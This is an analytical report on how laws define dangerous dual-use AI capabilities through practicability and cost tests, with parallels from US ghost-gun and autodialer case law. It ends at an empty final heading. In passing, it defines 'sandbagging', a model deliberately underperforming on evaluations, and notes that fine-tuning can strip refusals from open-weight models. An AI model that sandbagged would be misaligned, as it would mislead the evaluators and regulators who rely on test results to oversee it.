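# Practicability and cost tests in legal definitions of dual-use AI capabilities

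## What practicability and cost tests are

Practicability tests and cost tests are two ways for a law or safety policy to define when an artificial intelligence (AI) model has a dangerous capability. A practicability test depends on whether a specified kind of actor could use the capability in practice, given realistic skill, time and tools. A cost test depends on how much money, time or labour it takes to make the capability usable. Lawmakers need such tests because most of these capabilities are dual-use, meaning they have both legitimate and seriously harmful uses. For example, a model that finds flaws in software can help people repair the software or break into it. A covered capability is one that brings the model, its developer or its user under a legal or policy duty.

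Suppose a model completes a harmful task once in ten tries, at $40 a try. Even if nobody disputes these measurements, it is unclear whether the model "has" the capability. Its developer can say that it fails nine times in ten, and a regulator can reply that a success costs $400 on average, which most people who would want one could afford. More testing would not settle the disagreement, because it is about what having a capability should mean in a rule.

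### Four kinds of definition

A legal definition can cover whatever is possible in principle, only what is usable as it stands, or also what becomes usable after limited effort. It can also presume capability from a proxy instead of measuring it.

If possibility in principle is enough, a single success proves the capability, so the one-in-ten model has it. But this definition would cover almost every model, because language models choose each piece of output partly by chance, which gives nearly any text some probability above zero. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026), a study of how reinforcement learning changes what models can solve, addresses the same problem with two thresholds. One is just above zero and marks statistical impossibility, and the other is higher and marks tasks that the model solves reliably. One success in ten probably falls between them. If a statute uses only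 the phrase "capable of", a court has to guess which threshold the legislature meant.

A definition limited to immediately usable capabilities covers only what a model can do as people receive it. It excludes a model that the developer has trained to refuse the harmful task, even if someone could remove the refusal in an afternoon. Such a definition is fairly easy to apply, but developers can also easily avoid it by training the model to refuse.

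Extending the definition to capabilities that become usable after limited effort closes that gap. Executive Order 14110, a US order issued in October 2023 and no longer in force, did this by including models that someone could "easily" modify to perform dangerous tasks. The scope of such a definition depends on how much effort it allows. *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026), a machine-learning paper, draws a similar distinction between latent capabilities, which a user can bring out by prompting the model or steering its internal activity, and absent ones, which require explicit training. The legal line could fall elsewhere, because weeks of expert prompting can cost more than a short training run. In that case, a rule based on effort would have to treat the prompting as the greater obstacle.

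A proxy threshold avoids these questions by using a measurable input in place of capability. The European Union (EU) AI Act, as *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) recounts, presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. Outside AI, the EU's Digital Services Act uses a threshold of 45 million monthly users to identify very large online platforms. A proxy covers or exempts the one-in-ten model regardless of its success rate. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*, a study of US and EU drafting choices, points out that computing power is a proxy for capability, which is itself a proxy for risk, so a rule based on computing power can drift from its purpose. The study also gives the main reason for using such a rule anyway, which is that a developer can estimate computing power before training starts, when nobody can yet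 measure the model's capabilities.

Practicability and cost tests supply what the words "usable" and "limited effort" leave open, namely usable by whom, and limited to what.

### Models, modifications and prices

A language model consists largely of numbers, called parameters or weights, that determine how it turns an input into an output. In training, a developer repeatedly adjusts these numbers using large amounts of data. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations this takes, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). The largest training runs probably passed 10^26 FLOP in 2025, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, a legal blog's summary of an international scientific assessment. Inference means running the finished model to produce output. Providers usually price it per million tokens, which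 are pieces of text about the size of a short word. Each attempt at a task therefore adds to the cost of inference, whereas the developer pays for training only once.

Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a smaller set of examples. It can add a skill or remove a refusal. Elicitation is the broader work of getting a model to perform as well as it can, through prompting, tools, fine-tuning or more inference. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) uses "scaffolding" for extra software that helps a model with a task, such as access to a calculator, and "sandbagging" for when a model performs below its capabilities on an evaluation. Both matter to a legal test because a low score may mean that the model cannot do the task or that the tester did not elicit its best performance.

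An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and modify. A developer can monitor and refuse requests to a model it hosts, but has no such control over other people's copies once the weights are public. *The Open-Weight Paradox* adds that the modifications posing the greatest safety risks need negligible computing resources. If so, the cost of training a model is a very poor guide to the cost of making it dangerous after release.

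A rule also has to specify whether it measures the capability of a model or of a system. Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, reviewed more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents and found the boundary between the two unclear in many of them. They propose defining a model as the trained parameters plus the architecture, and a system as the model plus other components, including an interface for inputs and outputs. They illustrate why this matters with AlienChat, a Chinese chat application. A court convicted its developers of producing obscene material, placing the fault with them rather than the underlying model because the components they had added led the model to produce it. Similarly, a model may reach a success rate of one in ten only when it runs inside scaffolding that somebody has added.

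### The cost of a usable result

*Cost-of-Pass* (Erol, El and colleagues, 2025) gives a simple way to combine price with reliability. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the expected number of attempts up to and including the first success is 1/p. At a cost of c per attempt, the expected spending is c/p. For the model above, that is $40 divided by 0.1, or $400. If p is zero, the cost is infinite, meaning that no budget is large enough.

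Their measure counts only the attempts. Many legal definitions turn instead on conversion cost, the one-off cost of turning an item that cannot yet do the controlled thing into one that can. Write F for that cost and n for the number of usable results over which the user spreads it. The cost per success is then:

F/n + c/p

Suppose the model reaches its one-in-ten rate only after $5,000 of fine-tuning. The expected cost of a single result is then $5,000 + $400 = $5,400, but if the fine-tuning is spread over a hundred results, the expected cost of each falls to $50 + $400 = $450.

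A drafter can easily miss the choice between limiting the cost per result and limiting the total cost. The hundred results cost $450 each but $45,000 altogether. A rule that covers any model yielding the harmful result for under $1,000 would cover this one when used in bulk but exempt it when used by someone who needs only one result. A rule that covers the model only if total spending stays under $10,000 would do the reverse. Which rule is better depends on the harm. For fraud, the cost of each message matters most, but where one success could be a catastrophe, the total cost of achieving it is the better guide.

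The formula treats attempts as independent, but a user can show the model its error and let it try again. The chance of success can then change from one attempt to the next, so a single p no longer describes the model. *Seq@K* (2026) compares attempts made with and without feedback, and counts the charges up to the first attempt that passes.

It also assumes that the user can recognise a success. *The Next Challenge for Agentic Cybersecurity* (2026) ran OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra four times on each of 262 reverse-engineering tasks, which involve working out how a program operates from its compiled form. The model succeeded in all four attempts on 191 tasks and in none on two. On the other 69 it submitted both right and wrong answers, and telling them apart required a private grader. A user without such a grader has to pay for checking. If a check costs $60, each attempt costs $100 instead of $40,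 and the average cost of a confirmed success rises from $400 to $1,000. Checking a task in the physical world may require a laboratory experiment, and a failed attack on a computer network may alert the victim and prevent further attempts.

Averages can also mislead. *More Bang for the Buck* (2026) models repeated attempts mathematically and gives each problem its own success probability. An AI model with an average success rate of one in ten might succeed one time in ten on every problem, or every time on a tenth of the problems and never on the rest. If each attempt costs $40, the average cost per success is $400 in both cases. But in the second case, each success actually costs $40, and no amount of spending would solve the remaining problems.

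### Whose skill, how reliable, and when

Every quantity in the formula depends partly on who is using the model. A specialist may know which fine-tuning data to use and how to phrase the request, while a novice may pay someone else to modify the model and still succeed less often. The figures below are invented to illustrate how much the result can vary between users.

| Situation | F | c | p | n | Cost per usable result |
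|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case, one result | $5,000 | $40 | 0.1 | 1 | $5,400 |
| Starting case, a hundred results | $5,000 | $40 | 0.1 | 100 | $450 |
| Someone else has published the modified model | $0 | $40 | 0.1 | 1 | $400 |
| Novice user | $20,000 | $40 | 0.02 | 1 | $22,000 |
| Attempts at a tenth of the price, one result | $5,000 | $4 | 0.1 | 1 | $5,040 |
| Attempts at a tenth of the price, a hundred results | $5,000 | $4 | 0.1 | 100 | $90 |

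A definition that uses the phrase "usable in practice" without naming the user could mean any of these rows. The cost alone also doesn't show what the model adds. Bengio and colleagues describe uplift studies, which compare how well people do a task with an AI model and with a baseline such as the internet alone. Erol and colleagues build a similar comparison into their measure by taking the cheaper of the best model and a hired human expert. If an expert would do the task for $300, a model that does it for $400 saves an ordinary customer nothing. This comparison is weaker for harmful tasks because most experts would refuse to do them.

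A test should also specify the required probability of success. The chance of at least one success in k independent attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k. With p at 0.1, ten attempts cost $400 and give about a 65 per cent chance, so a user who spends exactly the average cost still fails about a third of the time. A 95 per cent chance takes 29 attempts, or $1,160, and requires that the user be able to keep trying after as many as 28 failures. If the task allows only one attempt, the chance is one in ten whatever the budget, and a rule requiring reliable performance on the first attempt would exclude this model.

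The result of a cost test also depends on when it is applied, because attempts get cheaper as inference prices fall and succeed more often as people learn to elicit more from the same weights. Erol and colleagues found that the cost of a correct answer to complex quantitative problems roughly halved every few months in the year to February 2025. The last two rows of the table suggest that bulk users gain most. Cheaper attempts cut their cost by four fifths but barely reduce the cost of a single result, most of which is the conversion. A cost test therefore needs to specify whether it uses prices on the day of release or the day of use. The choice matters especially for open-weight models, because nobody can recall the copies when the result changes.

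### What a definition does in law

*Defining Technologies of our Time* (Adams, Bogen and colleagues, 2026), a handbook for people who draft AI legislation, treats definitions as legal tools rather than technical descriptions. The law may require tests, reports or safeguards for a model that meets a definition but not for one that falls just outside it. A definition also lets people know in advance whether those duties apply to them. The US Supreme Court held in 1926 that a statute violates due process if people of ordinary intelligence "must necessarily guess at its meaning". Schuett (2019), in *Defining the scope of AI regulations*, uses that doctrine and the EU principle of legal certainty to derive the requirement that a legal definition be precise and understandable.

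A legal definition also limits the officials who apply it. In 2010 the US Department of Energy read the statutory term "small electric motor" to include motors of up to 3 horsepower. Manufacturers sued, arguing that anything above 1 horsepower was too powerful to be small. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* recounts that in 2011 a federal court found the statute ambiguous and deferred to the department's reasonable reading. The Supreme Court ended that kind of deference in *Loper Bright* (2024). Judges now decide for themselves which reading is more faithful to the statute, unless Congress has given the agency authority to define the term. An agency that wanted to translate "easily modified" into a dollar figure would have a much stronger legal position if the statute gave it that authority.

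A definition that is too wide makes developers test and report on models that pose little danger. Schuett ties this objection to the EU principle of proportionality, under which a rule may go no further than its aim requires. A definition that is too narrow leaves out dangerous models, which defeats the rule's purpose. Uncertainty can cause both problems at once. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* notes that some companies will overcomply out of caution while others will accidentally fail to comply and face penalties, leaving the public with more litigation and weaker protection.

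Schuett also asks that a definition be "practicable", meaning that a person applying it can decide a case with little effort from the information typically available. This requirement differs from a practicability test and can conflict with it. Testing what a novice could do with a model in a month requires someone to recruit novices, pay for the attempts and judge the results. Schuett objects to the Turing test as a legal standard on similar grounds, since no court could run it in every dispute. Counting FLOP is far easier, but it does not measure whether anyone could use the model to cause harm.

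Lawmakers and courts have had to make these choices before. US firearms statutes cover objects that someone could readily convert into a weapon, and a long dispute over telephone autodialers depended on the meaning of the word "capacity". Data protection law covers data from which someone could realistically identify a person. Export controls set technical limits for computers and encryption, while controls on nuclear material and drug precursors end once the substance is difficult enough to recover.

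## Firearms law: what "readily converted" means

US gun law has contained a conversion test since the Gun Control Act of 1968. The Act requires anyone in the business of making, importing or selling firearms to hold a federal licence, keep sales records and run background checks on private buyers. Manufacturers and importers must also put a serial number on each firearm. The Act defines a firearm as any "weapon" that will fire, that its maker designed to fire, or that "may readily be converted to expel a projectile by the action of an explosive". Congress specified that a starter gun, which fires blanks to start races, counts as a weapon. A separate clause covers the frame or receiver, the part that houses the firing mechanism.

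Congress did not specify how much time or money "readily" allows, or who would be doing the converting. "Easily modified" leaves the same gaps in AI definitions. The gaps became important when companies began to sell kits of parts that buyers could finish at home. Some sellers maintained that an unfinished kit was not a firearm, and sold kits without licences, background checks or serial numbers. The finished guns are commonly called "ghost guns" because they are so hard to trace. According to the Supreme Court's *Bondi v. VanDerStok* (2025), the main ruling on these kits, law-enforcement agencies submitted about 1,600 ghost guns for tracing in 2017 and more than 19,000 in 2021.

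### Earlier rulings on time and tools

Courts were interpreting "readily" long before the kits appeared, but under two different statutes. The National Firearms Act of 1934, which controls machineguns and short-barrelled shotguns more strictly than ordinary guns, covers a weapon that no longer works if someone can "readily" restore it to shoot. Restoring a weapon means returning it to what it once was, while "converted" in the Gun Control Act also covers turning an object into something it has never been.

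In 1971 a federal appeals court rejected the argument that the Gun Control Act's definition was too vague to apply to 16,179 Italian starter guns made under the name Molso. The times in the table below come from later cases. The entries for Mullins and the kit come from the Supreme Court. The others come from *Definition of "Frame or Receiver" and Identification of Firearms* (2022), a rule issued by the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF), which enforces both statutes.

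| Case | Test | Object | Time | Tools, parts and skill | Did it qualify? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smith (1973) | Restored | Machinegun | About 8 hours | Properly equipped machine shop | Yes |
| Catanzaro (1973) | Restored | Sawed-off shotgun | 1 hour | Missing parts obtainable from a Smith & Wesson plant | Yes |
| Seven Miscellaneous Firearms (1980) | Restored | Several military-type weapons | Not stated | Master gunsmith, gun shop and $65,000 of equipment | No |
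| One TRW, Model M14 (2006) | Restored | M14-type rifle | Up to 6 hours | All necessary parts present | Yes |
| TRW Rifle (2006) | Restored | TRW rifle | 2 hours | Ordinary tools, including a welder | Yes |
| Mullins (2006) | Converted | Starter gun | Under 1 hour | Power tool from a hardware store, no specialised knowledge | Yes |
| VanDerStok (2025) | Converted | Pistol kit | 21 minutes | Common tools and online videos | Yes |

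For conversion under the Gun Control Act, the longest time in the table is just under an hour. Every time above an hour comes from the restoration test, and the Supreme Court has since stressed that the two statutes use different language to address different problems. Smith therefore does not show that a kit can take eight hours and still count. Even for restoration, judges disagreed about whether six hours was too long. In *United States v. One TRW, Model M14*, Judge Karen Nelson Moore upheld the forfeiture of an unregistered rifle, but one member of the panel dissented.

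Time alone doesn't explain the results either. The machinegun in Smith needed a full working day in a machine shop, which would presumably have been expensive to equip, but the court evidently treated the shop as something a person could get access to. In *United States v. Seven Misc. Firearms* (1980), by contrast, the trial court counted the $65,000 of equipment against the government. The price may not have been the only reason, since testimony showed that replacement barrels for one of the rifles and the specialised conversion equipment were unavailable in the United States. Still, any cost test needs to specify whether the user already has the tools, can borrow them or must buy them, because converting the same weapon could require only a day's labour or tens of thousands of dollars.

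The $65,000 is also the only dollar figure in the table. Courts have mostly measured difficulty in hours, tools and skill, so they apply a practicability test in which cost plays a small part.

### ATF's eight factors

ATF drew on these rulings when it defined "readily" in 2022. Under its definition, a process is ready if it is "fairly or reasonably efficient, quick, and easy", even if a faster or easier one exists. The agency listed eight relevant factors:

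- time, meaning how long the process takes;
- ease, meaning how difficult it is;
- expertise, meaning the knowledge and skills it requires;
- equipment, meaning the tools it requires;
- availability of parts, meaning whether the user needs more parts and how easily they can get them;
- expense, meaning how much it costs;
- scope, meaning how much of the object has to change;
- feasibility, meaning whether the process would damage or destroy the object, or make it malfunction.

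Most of these factors are components of what the previous section called conversion cost. Feasibility is closer to the probability of success, since a botched conversion can ruin the object and force the user to buy another. ATF did not say how to combine the factors. In its 2021 proposal, quoted in the trade magazine Small Arms Review, ATF wrote that no single factor controls. The final text omits that phrase but assigns no weights, so a manufacturer whose product takes two hours and no skill to convert cannot calculate whether it counts as "readily" converted.

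The rule's worked examples are more informative than its list. In one, a blank for an AR-15, a popular semi-automatic rifle, is not a receiver if nobody has machined or marked the critical interior areas and the seller supplies no tools or instructions that would make it easy to finish. A blank sold with a compatible jig, a guide that holds the piece and shows where to drill, is a receiver, because a person with common hand tools and online instructions can readily complete it. The metal may be identical in both cases, but the jig reduces the skill and time the buyer needs.

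The text covers tools that the seller makes available or that someone possesses with the item. This makes sense if the purpose is to measure what a buyer could do in practice, and it closes a loophole for companies that sell the blank and the jig in separate boxes. It is less clear whether the text applies when an unconnected company sells the jig. Before 2022, ATF had looked only at how complete the object itself was, and Justice Clarence Thomas later objected that a drill guide cannot turn a piece of metal into a receiver. The majority in VanDerStok left that question for another case.

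ATF also excludes a forging, casting, unmachined body or similar article from the definition until it is "clearly identifiable as an unfinished component part of a weapon". Blocks of metal and liquid polymer therefore remain unregulated, however easily someone could turn them into a gun.

### The Supreme Court's yardstick

Manufacturers, home gunsmiths and others challenged the rule before ATF could enforce it. A trial court in Texas set it aside, and the Fifth Circuit appeals court agreed that the Gun Control Act covers no kits, regardless of how complete they are. In March 2025 the Supreme Court reversed that decision by 7 to 2.

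Justice Neil Gorsuch, writing for the majority, based his analysis on Polymer80's "Buy Build Shoot" kit, which contained every part needed for a Glock-style semi-automatic pistol. In an ATF test, a person who had never encountered the kit built a gun from it in 21 minutes, using common tools and publicly available YouTube videos. This is strong evidence that the kit was easy to finish, but it is a single trial, and someone new to the kit may still be skilled with tools. The Court did not specify how unskilled the user must be.

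The first legal question was whether the kit was a "weapon" as sold. Gorsuch reasoned that people call an unfinished product by the name of the finished one when its purpose is obvious. Someone who buys a flat-packed table from IKEA calls it a table before assembling it, and a rifle in pieces for cleaning is still a weapon. The Act's wording supported this reading, because it counts a starter gun as a weapon before anyone alters it, and Congress would have had little reason to mention conversion if it meant to cover only guns that already work.

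The second question was whether someone could "readily" convert the kit. To answer it, the Court used the starter gun as what this report calls a reference object. A starter gun cannot normally fire a bullet, because its maker deliberately blocks the barrel, and it is not designed to fire one. Yet Congress named it as an example of a covered weapon, so it must qualify by the only remaining route, ready conversion. The Mullins case had shown that a person without specialised knowledge could convert one in less than an hour with a tool from a hardware store. The kit required no more time, effort, expertise or specialised equipment than that, so it qualified too.

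With this method, the Court did not have to choose a number or rank ATF's eight factors. The comparison is enough when the new object, like the kit, is no harder to convert than the reference object in any respect. It does not settle whether a kit qualifies if it takes twenty minutes but needs a $3,000 machine, or if it needs only a screwdriver but takes three hours. The Court also did not hold that anything harder to convert than a starter gun is exempt. An object as easy to convert as the starter gun certainly counts as readily converted, but the upper limit on difficulty remains unknown.

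Gorsuch acknowledged this with the puzzle of the heap. If someone removes grains from a heap of sand one at a time, at some point it stops being a heap, but no particular grain makes the difference. Likewise, a kit can be so incomplete or cumbersome to assemble that nobody could fairly call it a weapon capable of ready conversion, but he declined to say at what point that happens.

He could decline because the challengers had brought a facial challenge, an attack on the rule as a whole instead of on its application to a particular product. They had argued that the Act covers no kits, so a single qualifying kit was enough to defeat their challenge. A company can still argue that the Act does not cover a much less complete kit.

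The Court applied similar reasoning to frames and receivers. Polymer80 also sold a pistol frame that differed from a finished one mainly in having a few extra plastic tabs. According to the evidence, a novice could remove the tabs within minutes and then drill the few remaining holes. The majority held that this was already a "frame", although the clause on frames and receivers does not mention conversion. It relied partly on ATF's decades-long practice of treating some unfinished frames as firearms, which the challengers said they did not object to.

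### How cheaper tools changed the Act's reach

The wording of the 1968 definition had not changed by 2025, but it covered many more products. The Court explained this by quoting ATF, which said that when Congress passed the Act, the milling equipment, materials and designs cost far too much for individuals to make guns practically or reliably. That was no longer true once 3D printing and reinforced polymers were available.

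Few people would say that an owner can readily convert a half-finished steel frame into a working part if only a machinist with a milling machine can complete it. If a company instead moulds the frame in polymer and leaves the buyer only some tabs to remove and holes to drill, the remaining work takes minutes with hand tools, and free online videos reduce the skill required. The polymer frame meets the test, even though Congress hasn't changed the law, because finishing it takes so much less time, skill and equipment.

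Cheaper production also allowed companies to choose how much work to leave for the buyer. Sellers who wanted to attract customers while avoiding the Act had a reason to do nearly all of the manufacturing and stop just short of what ATF would call a firearm. These frames became known as "80% receivers", a term that ATF does not accept and federal law does not use. When a legal test depends on how nearly finished a product is, sellers can be expected to make products that fall just short of the threshold. Of about 45,240 attempts to trace suspected home-made guns, only about 445 (roughly 1%) led ATF to an individual buyer.

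The passage on costs was background to the Court's reasoning. The majority never said outright that "readily" should be judged by current technology, but it applied the test that way. The 21 minutes depended on instructions from YouTube, and the time for converting a starter gun came from a 2006 case, not from evidence about tools in 1968.

It therefore remains open whether the standard changes as tools improve. If courts compare a kit with the work of converting a starter gun today, better tools make both jobs easier, and a product comes within the Act only when it becomes as easy to finish as a starter gun. If they treat "less than an hour" as a fixed limit, each improvement in tools brings in more products. The weakness of the first approach is that manufacturers could redesign starter guns to be much harder to convert, and a comparison with the new models would then cover objects that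 nobody would have thought readily convertible in 1968. The Court did not need to choose, since 21 minutes is quick under either approach.

ATF's exclusion of raw material limits how far cheaper tools can extend the definition. Suppose an affordable machine could mill a block of aluminium into a working receiver in twenty minutes at the press of a button. Judged by time, ease and expertise, the block would be about as readily converted as the Polymer80 kit. It would still fall outside the rule, because nobody can identify a plain block as an unfinished part of a weapon. Without such an exclusion, ATF could end up licensing the sale of metal. But the exclusion also means the rule would miss what might by then be the easiest way to make an untraceable gun.

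### The dissents and the AR-15

Thomas thought the kit failed at the first step because a weapon is something to fight with, and a box of unfinished parts is not one until somebody completes it. He regarded the starter gun as an exception that Congress had written in by name, so courts could not add similar objects. He added that starter guns and dismantled rifles normally have working frames or receivers, while the kits do not. The majority replied that nothing in the Act requires a weapon to have a fully functional frame, and that a gun complete except for one easily added screw in its frame would plainly qualify.

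Thomas's point about the starter gun has some merit. A legislature might name an object because it is typical or because the definition would otherwise exclude it, and the text of the Act does not show which Congress intended. If the starter gun is an oddity, it is a poor standard for judging other objects. The majority's reading has the advantage of giving "readily" some measurable content, which Thomas does not try to do.

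His argument about frames is stronger. Congress wrote "readily" into the clause on weapons and left it out of the next clause, on frames and receivers. As recently as 2021, ATF had told a court that an unfinished frame does not become a firearm merely because someone can readily convert it into a frame. The majority answered that words such as "frame" can cover unfinished objects even without "readily", and that another section of the Act uses "frame" for some incomplete and unconventional parts.

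The most alarming consequence the challengers raised concerned the AR-15, which fires one shot for each pull of the trigger, whereas a machinegun keeps firing. The National Firearms Act defines a machinegun to include the weapon's frame or receiver. Judge Andrew Oldham of the Fifth Circuit wrote that anyone can convert an AR-15 into a machinegun with cheap pieces of metal, even a coat hanger. He argued that if an object counts as whatever someone could readily turn it into, millions of AR-15 owners possess illegal machineguns and are "felons-in-waiting".

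The Supreme Court called these fears misplaced. It noted the government's statement that AR-15 receivers do not qualify as machinegun receivers, and said its analysis of one statute did not suggest otherwise under the other. Differences in wording support this. In a ruling on the KG-9 pistol, ATF read "readily restorable" to mean weapons that could previously fire automatically, which an ordinary AR-15 never could. But the same ruling classified the KG-9 as a machinegun under another part of the definition, because its design allowed automatic fire after a simple modification. Thomas also said that ATF's regulations give "frame or receiver" the same meaning under both statutes, which the majority did not discuss. Owners therefore have the government's assurance and a good argument from the text, but no holding settles the matter.

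Justice Samuel Alito dissented on procedure. He agreed that the Act covers the two Polymer80 products, which he described as extreme cases, but he thought the parties had never properly argued whether one valid application is enough to uphold a regulation. Thomas warned that under such a standard an agency could copy a statutory definition, add whatever it liked, and the regulation would always survive. The majority answered that the challengers had not disputed the standard, and it left the correct test for a future case.

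The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Upholds ATF "Ghost Gun" Regulation in Bondi v. VanDerStok* (2025) compares the ruling with *Garland v. Cargill* (2024), in which the Court struck down ATF's classification of bump stocks (devices that speed up a rifle's fire) as machineguns. Both results depended on statutory wording, which Congress can change.

### Is "readily" too vague?

A manufacturer who misjudges what "readily" means can face a fine or prison. During the rulemaking, critics argued that the word violates due process because people cannot tell in advance what the law requires. ATF (2022) replied that courts had repeatedly rejected this argument, including in the Molso case. In one of the TRW cases, the judges read "readily" in its ordinary sense, which may concern either time or method, and insisted on determining its limits from context.

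A more pointed version of the objection came up in a challenge to a New York law covering any ammunition magazine that someone could readily restore or convert to hold more than ten rounds. The challengers argued that whether a magazine qualifies depends on the knowledge, skill and tools of the person doing the work. In 2015 the Second Circuit rejected the claim, noting that similar wording had been in federal law since 1994 and that nothing in the record showed it had caused confusion. That reasonably answers the constitutional question, but it leaves manufacturers without guidance on whose skill counts, and two decades without recorded confusion may only mean that few products were borderline cases.

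In VanDerStok, Justice Brett Kavanaugh joined the majority but wrote that the line "is not entirely clear". He was reassured by the mental state the government must prove for each offence. To convict someone of breaking the licensing, record-keeping or serial-number rules, it must prove that the person acted "willfully", knowing that the conduct was unlawful. The background-check offence requires only that the person acted "knowingly", with knowledge of the facts, so an honest mistake about the law is generally no defence. Kavanaugh noted that the government had said it would probably not prosecute someone who was unaware of breaking the law, and suggested that such a defendant might have a due-process argument.

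Justice Sonia Sotomayor thought the worry was unfounded because dealers and manufacturers had complied with the Act for more than fifty years, and a company in doubt could submit its product to ATF for classification. This is probably the best practical remedy for an open-ended test, because the company gets an answer before anyone risks prosecution. But ATF can withdraw its answer. Its 2022 rule withdrew earlier decisions that particular unfinished frames, receivers and kits were not firearms, so a company that had built a business on one of those decisions had to ask again. Commenters had also complained that classification letters are neither public nor binding, so one company's answer gives little guidance to others.

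ATF tried to reduce the uncertainty by excluding raw material and giving worked examples. These help a manufacturer whose product resembles one of the examples. Other manufacturers rely mainly on asking the agency for clarity, and on the requirement to prove wilfulness for protection.

### The rule in late 2026

The rule survived in court but could still change, because President Trump's Executive Order 14206 directed a review of federal firearms regulations. ATF said in the frame-or-receiver entry of its *New Era of Reform Questions and Answers*, last updated on 7 May 2026, that legal reviews of the "more technically challenging" rules were continuing. If ATF decides that changes are necessary, it will publish a proposal and take public comments before making the changes final. As of 16 November 2026, ATF's *Repeal*, a list of rules the agency is withdrawing, included its regulations on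 stabilising braces and bump stocks but not the frame-or-receiver rule, which suggests that the 2022 definition was still in force.

Withdrawing the rule would remove the eight factors, the worked examples and the exclusion for raw material, but it would not change the word "readily" in the Gun Control Act or the Supreme Court's conclusion that a kit as easy to finish as a starter gun is already a firearm.

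## Telephone autodialers: what "capacity" means

The Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991, which restricts automated calls in the United States, has no equivalent of the word "readily", which limits conversion in the Gun Control Act. It bars anyone from using an automatic telephone dialing system, or autodialer, to call a mobile phone without the recipient's prior consent, except in an emergency. Congress defined an autodialer as "equipment which has the capacity" to store or produce telephone numbers "using a random or sequential number generator" and to dial them. "Capacity" could refer to what a device does now or to what it could do after some change, and the definition does not specify how large that change can be.

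The answer matters because the recipient of an unlawful call can sue for at least $500. A court can triple that sum if the caller broke the law knowingly or wilfully, and the Act does not cap the total. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which implements the Act, has treated text messages as calls since 2003, so one mass text can create millions of dollars in liability.

### The Commission's 2015 reading

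Early telemarketing machines made up ten-digit numbers and dialled them. The FCC found that by 2003 telemarketers had moved to calling from lists, which was far more cost-effective. It responded by ruling that autodialers include predictive dialers, which call numbers from a stored list and estimate when a sales agent will be free to talk.

The FCC went further in 2015, when it voted 3 to 2 to adopt an order answering 21 petitions from companies and trade associations, according to Kelley Drye's *A First Look at the FCC’s 2015 TCPA Declaratory Ruling and Order* (2015). Several petitioners wanted "capacity" to mean what equipment could do in its current configuration. The Commission refused, reasoning that manufacturers design software-controlled equipment to be flexible, so its capacity includes features that an owner can switch on or that new software can add.

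The order required "more than a theoretical potential" for modification, but its example of equipment that failed this requirement was a rotary-dial phone. National Law Review's *FCC's Latest TCPA Ruling Opens Floodgates Even Wider* reports that Commissioner Michael O'Rielly found it telling that the Commission had to go back to such an old device to find one it would exclude.

When companies challenged the order, the two sides argued over how people ordinarily use the word "capacity". The FCC's *Brief for Respondents* (2016) gives the example of a factory that makes 1,000 widgets a week but could make 2,500 if its owner hired night and weekend staff. The owner could fairly tell a customer that the factory has the capacity to make 2,500. An opponent quoted in Mondaq's *FCC Digs In Its Heels on TCPA Autodialer Definition* replied that nobody would say Lambeau Field, an 80,000-seat stadium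 in Green Bay, Wisconsin, has the capacity to seat all 104,000 residents of the city just because a builder could add the seats. Both examples sound right, probably because hiring a night shift is routine while extending a stadium is a construction project. If so, ordinary usage already depends on how much work the change takes.

### Two questions instead of two labels

The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, took much the same view in *ACA International v. FCC* (2018). The challengers argued that "capacity" means present ability, not potential ability. The court doubted that this distinction would settle the word's meaning. Even if "capacity" means only present ability, an ordinary phone that becomes an autodialer at the touch of a button has that capacity before anyone touches the button. Almost any reading of the word therefore covers some future state that the device reaches only after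 someone acts.

The court replaced the labels with two questions. The first was how much it takes to make the device work as an autodialer, which could be "the simple flipping of a switch" or "a top-to-bottom reconstruction". This is an ease test, like "readily" in firearms law. The second was what kinds of equipment, and how broad a range of it, would then fall under the Act. The court decided the case on this second question, which checks whether the result of the ease test is too broad.

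Nobody disputed that an app could turn essentially any smartphone into an autodialer. Commissioner Ajit Pai had called the change trivial in his dissent, and the FCC did not contradict him. By the end of 2016, nearly 80 per cent of American adults owned a smartphone. The FCC had also ruled that any uninvited call from a device with the capacity to autodial broke the law, even if the caller had not used that feature. Under these rulings, a person who sent ten people a group invitation to a party without first getting their consent would owe at least $5,000.

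The court held that the Act could not reasonably reach so far. Congress had based the Act in 1991 on findings that some 30,000 businesses were using telemarketing and that more than 300,000 solicitors were calling over 18 million Americans a day. The FCC's reading would have extended it to hundreds of millions of ordinary callers. The court compared this with a 1999 case in which the Supreme Court rejected a reading of "disability" that would have covered some 160 million people, when Congress had referred to 43 million. Courts can use such findings to judge whether a reading is too broad, which is much harder when the legislature has recorded no estimate. Congress can also override such a ruling, as it did by amending the disability statute.

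In court, the FCC said that it had never decided whether smartphones were autodialers. The judges answered that, if so, the order would fail for a different reason. The FCC's own brief argued that the Firefox browser has the capacity to play Flash videos because the user can download a plug-in. The Commission therefore needed to explain why downloading software would not also give a smartphone the capacity to autodial, and it did not. Its rotary phone example did not supply an explanation, because users cannot add software to a rotary phone.

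The Commission had also warned that a narrower reading would leave "little or no modern dialing equipment" within the definition. The court was not persuaded. It reasoned that Congress need not have intended the term to cover modern equipment forever, and noted that the same provision also protects pagers, which hardly anyone uses now. The court suggested that if broad coverage became necessary, the FCC could probably grant exemptions to protect ordinary smartphone users.

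The judges were reviewing whether the FCC's interpretation was reasonable, so they struck it down without adopting their own definition or stating how broad is too broad. The breadth check also makes a device's legal status depend partly on its popularity. A specialised office dialer and a smartphone might need the same two-minute download, but the smartphone would be exempt because most adults own one. This is a sensible way to work out whom Congress meant to regulate, but a less sensible way to measure danger, because a common device can do as much harm as a rare one.

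The court worried that nearly every American would become a "TCPA-violator-in-waiting". Judge Oldham had a similar fear about AR-15 owners. The Supreme Court could avoid that problem in VanDerStok because the kits were a narrow class of products that sellers had designed for conversion.

### Current functions

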